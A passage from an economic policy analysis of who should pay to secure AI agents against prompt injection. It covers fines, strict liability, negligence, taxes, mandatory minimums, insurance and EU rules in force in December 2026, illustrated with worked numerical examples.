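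*v*₁*P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *v*₂[1 − *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)] − *c*₁*x*₁.

(The conference version of the paper prints a plus sign before the fine, here and in the negligence formula below, but Varian's results follow only with a minus.) The vendor now gains from extra effort in two ways, by protecting its own stake and by avoiding the fine, so it stops where

(*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *c*₁.

This is also the condition for the social optimum. In the example, the vendor does ln 50, or 3.91, units of work and reaches 98% security at a cost of 2.35. The customer does nothing, because on its own it would have stopped at 95%. The combined payoff rises from 25.5 to 27.1, counting the fine as a transfer. Fining the customer instead would give 96.7% security at a cost of 3.40, so the government has to know who can do the work more cheaply.

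The vendor could also pay the 20 to the customer, whether or not it was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. The customer's payoff becomes

20*P* + 20(1 − *P*) − *x*₂ = 20 − *x*₂,

so it makes no effort. That does no harm under total effort, where the customer should leave the work to the vendor anyway. Varian warns, however, that customers who receive more than they lost might want to be breached, and that one failure could bring many plaintiffs who each seek as much as possible.

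Under best shot, compensating the customer has an advantage over a fine. A fine still allows the equilibrium in which the customer does all the work, because a vendor that already gets 95% security from that work won't spend 2.35 to raise it to 98%. Full compensation removes that equilibrium, because a customer who expects it won't do the work, and the vendor then has to.

### When both parties should do some work

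An agent's security usually depends on both the vendor's hardening and the customer's access limits. In the earlier example with 15 customers, stopping an attack on a customer was worth 4 to that customer and 1 to the vendor, and the vendor did far too little hardening. The table shows what happens if the vendor also has to pay 4 for each breach, either to the government or to the customer.

| Rule | Vendor's layer | Each customer's layer | Protection | Combined payoff |
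|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% | 42% | 21.4 |
| Vendor pays a fine | 64% | 14% | 69% | 29.8 |
| Vendor compensates the customer | 75% | 0% | 75% | 28.1 |
| Social optimum | 60% | 20% | 68% | 30.0 |

Either rule is much better than none. Compensation gives more protection than the fine but a lower payoff, because customers stop limiting their agents' access and the vendor has to replace those limits with more expensive hardening. Reaching the exact optimum would take a second fine, charging the customer 1 per breach for the vendor's loss, so that each side faces the full loss of 5. Payments between the two can't achieve this, because whatever one pays the other receives.

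### Negligence when the lower effort counts

Holding the vendor strictly liable fails when security depends on the lower of two efforts, as when vendor and customer both store keys to the same data. A customer who expects full compensation has no reason to spend anything on guarding its keys, so it makes no effort, and a breach is certain however much the vendor spends.

Varian shows that a negligence rule works here. A court sets a level of due care equal to the social optimum, which is 2.71 units each in the example. After a breach, a party that met the standard owes nothing, and a party that fell short pays the other's loss. If the customer meets the standard and the vendor doesn't, the vendor receives

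*v*₁*P*(*x*₁) − *v*₂[1 − *P*(*x*₁)] − *c*₁*x*₁.

Another unit of effort is worth (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x*₁) − *c*₁ to the vendor. Because earlier units of effort help more, (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′ is higher than *c*₁ + *c*₂ until effort reaches the optimum, where the two are equal. The vendor therefore gains more than *c*₂ from each extra unit and keeps adding effort until it reaches 2.71. It then earns 6.6, compared with 4.7 if it stayed at 2.30, its choice without the rule.

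Varian notes that other equilibria remain and suggests that the standard helps the parties settle on the best one. In this example, however, if careless parties owe each other damages, the only equilibrium left is the one where both meet the standard. If neither makes any effort, the vendor owes the customer 20. It can avoid this by spending 2.71, even though the breach would still happen. The customer has the same kind of reason to comply.

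The court has to choose the right standard, though. If it demanded 4 units, both parties would still comply, but their combined payoff would be 21.5, less than the 22.4 they can reach with no rule. The court also has to find out who was careless. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, object that liability is costly to apply because the cause of a loss is hard to establish. If a thief uses a key that both the vendor and the customer held, it may be impossible to tell whose copy he stole.

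### Taxes and subsidies

A planner could avoid arguments about blame by paying parties for effort that helps others and taxing those who benefit. Ideally, the scheme would achieve the social optimum, every party would prefer joining to staying out alone, and the planner wouldn't pay out more than it collected. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no tax scheme can guarantee all three conditions in every security game.

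In one of their counterexamples, a central party's effort protects everyone else. Suppose a toolmaker's component connects to the agents of nine companies. The toolmaker and the nine companies would each lose 100 in a breach. The chance of a breach at each is e^(−*x*), where *x* is the toolmaker's effort plus any effort by the company itself, and a unit of effort costs 10.

Without a subsidy, the toolmaker puts in 2.30 units of effort, which leaves everyone with a 10% risk. The social optimum is 4.61 units, which lowers the risk to 1%. The extra effort raises the toolmaker's total costs from 33 to 47, so it needs a subsidy of at least 14. The nine companies together gain 81, more than enough to pay for the subsidy.

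But a company that refuses to join still gets most of the benefit. Without that company, the other members would still have the toolmaker do 4.50 units, and the outsider's risk would be 1.1%. Joining lowers its expected loss by only 0.11, so it won't pay more than that. The nine companies would contribute about 1 in total, and the planner would be 13 short.

In this example, the planner runs a deficit whenever there are three or more parties. Naghizadeh and Liu's other counterexample, which approximates a weakest link, is less troubling. No scheme in that example balances its budget once the group is larger than 2(e/2)^ρ, where a higher ρ means a closer approximation. The limit is about 9 parties when ρ is 5 and 43 when ρ is 10. Taxes can therefore work for larger groups as the game gets closer to a true weakest link, presumably because a party that leaves the scheme and cuts its effort suffers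 from its own weakness.

*TASHAROK* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues) studies taxes for settings where an attacker moves from one organization's systems to the next. It shows that two standard tax schemes can each run a deficit at the social optimum, even when everyone has to take part. It also calculates how much each defender would willingly pay when the attacker has to break through them in a fixed order. Suppose four defenders each have a budget of 1 unit and would each lose 100 if breached. Acting alone, each protects its own system, but the social optimum is to spend all 4 units on the first system, which protects everybody.

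| Position in the chain | Expected loss, acting alone | Expected loss at the optimum | Most it would pay to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 1.8 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

The last defender pays nothing because the three ahead of it already protect it. These figures are based on comparing joining with no cooperation at all. A defender might offer less if it could stay out while the others cooperated.

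A government can give up one of the three conditions. In their 2013 paper, Naghizadeh and Liu describe a scheme that reaches the optimum with a balanced budget if everyone takes part, and suggest that a government could require participation from firms that want to do business with it. The government could instead cover the shortfall. In the toolmaker example, 13 of public money would bring the ten firms a net gain of 67 before taxes and subsidies.

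### A required minimum

Minimum standards are simpler than taxes, and a large simulation suggests that they can outperform free choice. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) models ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The simulation has 5,000 defenders, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers, with wealth based on the revenues of large companies. The ransom costs, recovery costs and share of attacks that defenders stop (28% on average) come from industry data. Hastings and Sethumadhavan assumed that firms stop this 28% of attacks with typical security spending, about 1% of their resources a year.

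In each round, every defender invests in security, buys insurance or does neither, depending on which minimizes its expected loss for that round. Each criminal group picks 100 targets at random and attacks those that look profitable and that it can afford to attack. The simulation ran 100 times under each policy.

| Required spending per round | What happened to the defenders |
|---|---|
| None | Lost everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
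| 1% of resources | Lost everything, mostly to security spending |
| 2% | Attacks soon stopped, and defenders kept a sizeable share of their wealth |
| 3% to 5% | Attacks stopped, but defenders spent more than they needed to |

In the simulation, defenders who had to spend 2% each round spent less in total than those who had to spend 1%. Under the 1% rule, criminals lived off small, weak firms for about 700 rounds, until even the well-defended firms had run out of money. Under the 2% rule, criminals never had enough money to attack. Each ransom a weak firm pays finances attacks on other firms, so weak defense harms others even though simulated defenders can't infect one another, and no defender counts that harm when it decides what to spend.

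The 2% figure deserves little weight. In Hastings and Sethumadhavan's published formulas, part of each round's spending carries over to the next, so a steady 1% eventually stops about 40% of attacks, not 28%. A steady 2% stops 71%. Without the carry-over it would stop 52%, and criminals might not have given up. Economic growth matters even more. When defenders' wealth grew by 1% or more per round, it outpaced their losses even though their security fell to nothing. Hastings and Sethumadhavan decline to draw strong conclusions from that version of the model.

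In the simulation, attacking a firm that stops 71% of attacks and would pay a $2 million ransom costs the criminals about $1.2 million per attempt. A prompt injection may cost cents to send and a few hundred dollars to develop, so a rule that works by making attacks unaffordable would probably need to be much stricter for agents.

### Is a flat minimum right when one entry point is far weaker?

The simulation treats security as one quantity that any spending improves. A company with a weak agent but better-trained staff and solid software can meet such a rule and still be exposed. In the example with three entry points, a thief gained 100 from breaching any of them, and the agent was the easiest to attack and the most expensive to harden.

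| Rule | Company's spending | Thief's best profit |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least 150, on anything | 150, all on software | 90 |
| Spend at least 50 on each entry point | 150 | 65 |
| Make every entry point cost at least 70 to attack | 150 | 30 |

Under the loosest rule, a company might choose to improve software because improvements there are cheapest. Under equal spending, it would have to spend 540 to deter the thief, compared with 240 if it could spend where needed. A minimum therefore works best when it applies to the result at the weakest entry point rather than to the size of the budget.

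Security results are harder to check than security budgets, because only adaptive tests give a realistic idea of how much effort it takes to hijack an agent. An agent's access is easier to check. A regulator could require a person's approval before any agent that reads strangers' messages can move money, and an inspector could verify this in the payment system. The rule would not affect agents that only answer questions.

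### Insurance

Insurance did little in the simulation: it redistributed losses without making attacks less profitable. When every defender had to buy it, the defenders still lost everything and the insurers ended about 10% richer. When insurers charged only what they expected to pay out, more defenders bought policies, but mostly those who would otherwise have done nothing.

Insurance can also weaken defenses. The company whose email agent had a 50% chance of causing a $400,000 breach did best to spend about $69,000 on security. If an insurer covered three quarters of any loss, the company would have only $50,000 of expected loss left to avoid. Spending $50,000 on security would remove 63% of that. Even the first dollar would barely pay for itself, and later dollars would save less than they cost, so the company would spend nothing. Its expected cost, including a fair premium, would be $200,000.

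If the insurer instead made the $69,000 of security a condition of cover, the premium would fall to about $37,500 and the company's expected cost to about $119,000. The insurer would have to check that the company kept its agent's access as narrow as promised. Hastings and Sethumadhavan didn't model such conditions, or policies that exclude certain losses, so their result doesn't rule out that insurance can improve security.

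### Rules in force in December 2026

The EU has the most relevant binding rules, and most of them put pressure on vendors.

| Rule | Date | Who is under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the EU market from December 9, 2026 | Makers of software and components, and importers |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Since September 11, 2026 | Makers of hardware and software |
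| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | From December 11, 2027 | Makers of hardware and software |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Published May 1, 2026 | Nobody by law |

**Product liability.** The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, which now include software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points to a recital that counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, while the old directive covered those placed before that date, so neither covered products launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Agents already on sale by that date stay under the old rules.

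A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. If the vendor withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect, which eases the problem of finding out what went wrong. Neither an attacker's involvement nor a contract term reduces the vendor's liability, but the victim's own fault can, which gives users some reason to stay careful.

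No vendor can make a model that resists every injection, so courts will have to decide how much resistance people are entitled to expect. A model isn't defective just because a better one exists. In practice, the test may therefore work more like a due-care standard for the product than like strict liability.

The directive covers only a small part of the problem. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property is excluded if its owner uses it only for work, and data is excluded if anyone uses it even partly for work. If an injection makes an agent delete someone's family photos, the vendor may have to pay, but a company whose accounts are deleted the same way has no claim under the directive. Stolen records also seem to fall outside it, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data and does not mention disclosure.

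Under the models, the vendor would do the hardening, because one vendor's work protects all its customers. The models would also include those customers' losses, which this law mostly leaves out.

**Reporting.** The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for products with digital elements. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security center. They have 24 hours to do so, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The duty also covers products already on the market, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026). Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 71 Entry into force and application*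 (2024), gives the date when the remaining duties apply.

Pooling warnings is close to a total-effort problem, in which parties with less at stake leave the reporting to others. A vendor is well placed to report attacks because it can see the same one arriving at many customers. But a duty to report fits ordinary software flaws better than prompt injections. A flaw in a mail program is specific enough to report and repair, while it isn't obvious that each new wording that fools a model counts as a vulnerability. A customer that gives its agent too much access also hasn't created a flaw in the vendor's product.

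**Official guidance.** CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released the joint guidance on agents with the Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies on May 1. It gives separate advice to those who design, develop, deploy and operate agents. It recommends that developers and vendors test their agents against attacks in simulated environments. It also recommends that operators limit privileges, widen an agent's access in stages, and decide which actions need a person's approval instead of leaving that to the agent.

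That division of work matches the models, but the guidance carries no penalties. It could matter more if courts came to treat it as evidence of due care. A court could then check whether a company's agent had permissions it didn't need. The guidance sets no threshold for hardening, however, and the agencies say that gaps in current tests make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This suggests using negligence rules for customers' access limits and making vendors pay for outcomes, since a court can count breaches more easily than it can judge a vendor's training.

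**Insurers' exclusions.** An insurer can exclude losses that AI causes, and has reason to when many clients run the same model and could all claim at once. A blanket exclusion puts the whole loss back on the customer. The company with the email agent would then again have reason to spend its $69,000, but doing so would not lower its premium, and the vendor would come under pressure only if customers started choosing more resistant models. The insurer could instead exclude only losses from agents that can pay strangers without a person's approval. A company could then keep its cover by adding an approval step, which the insurer can check.
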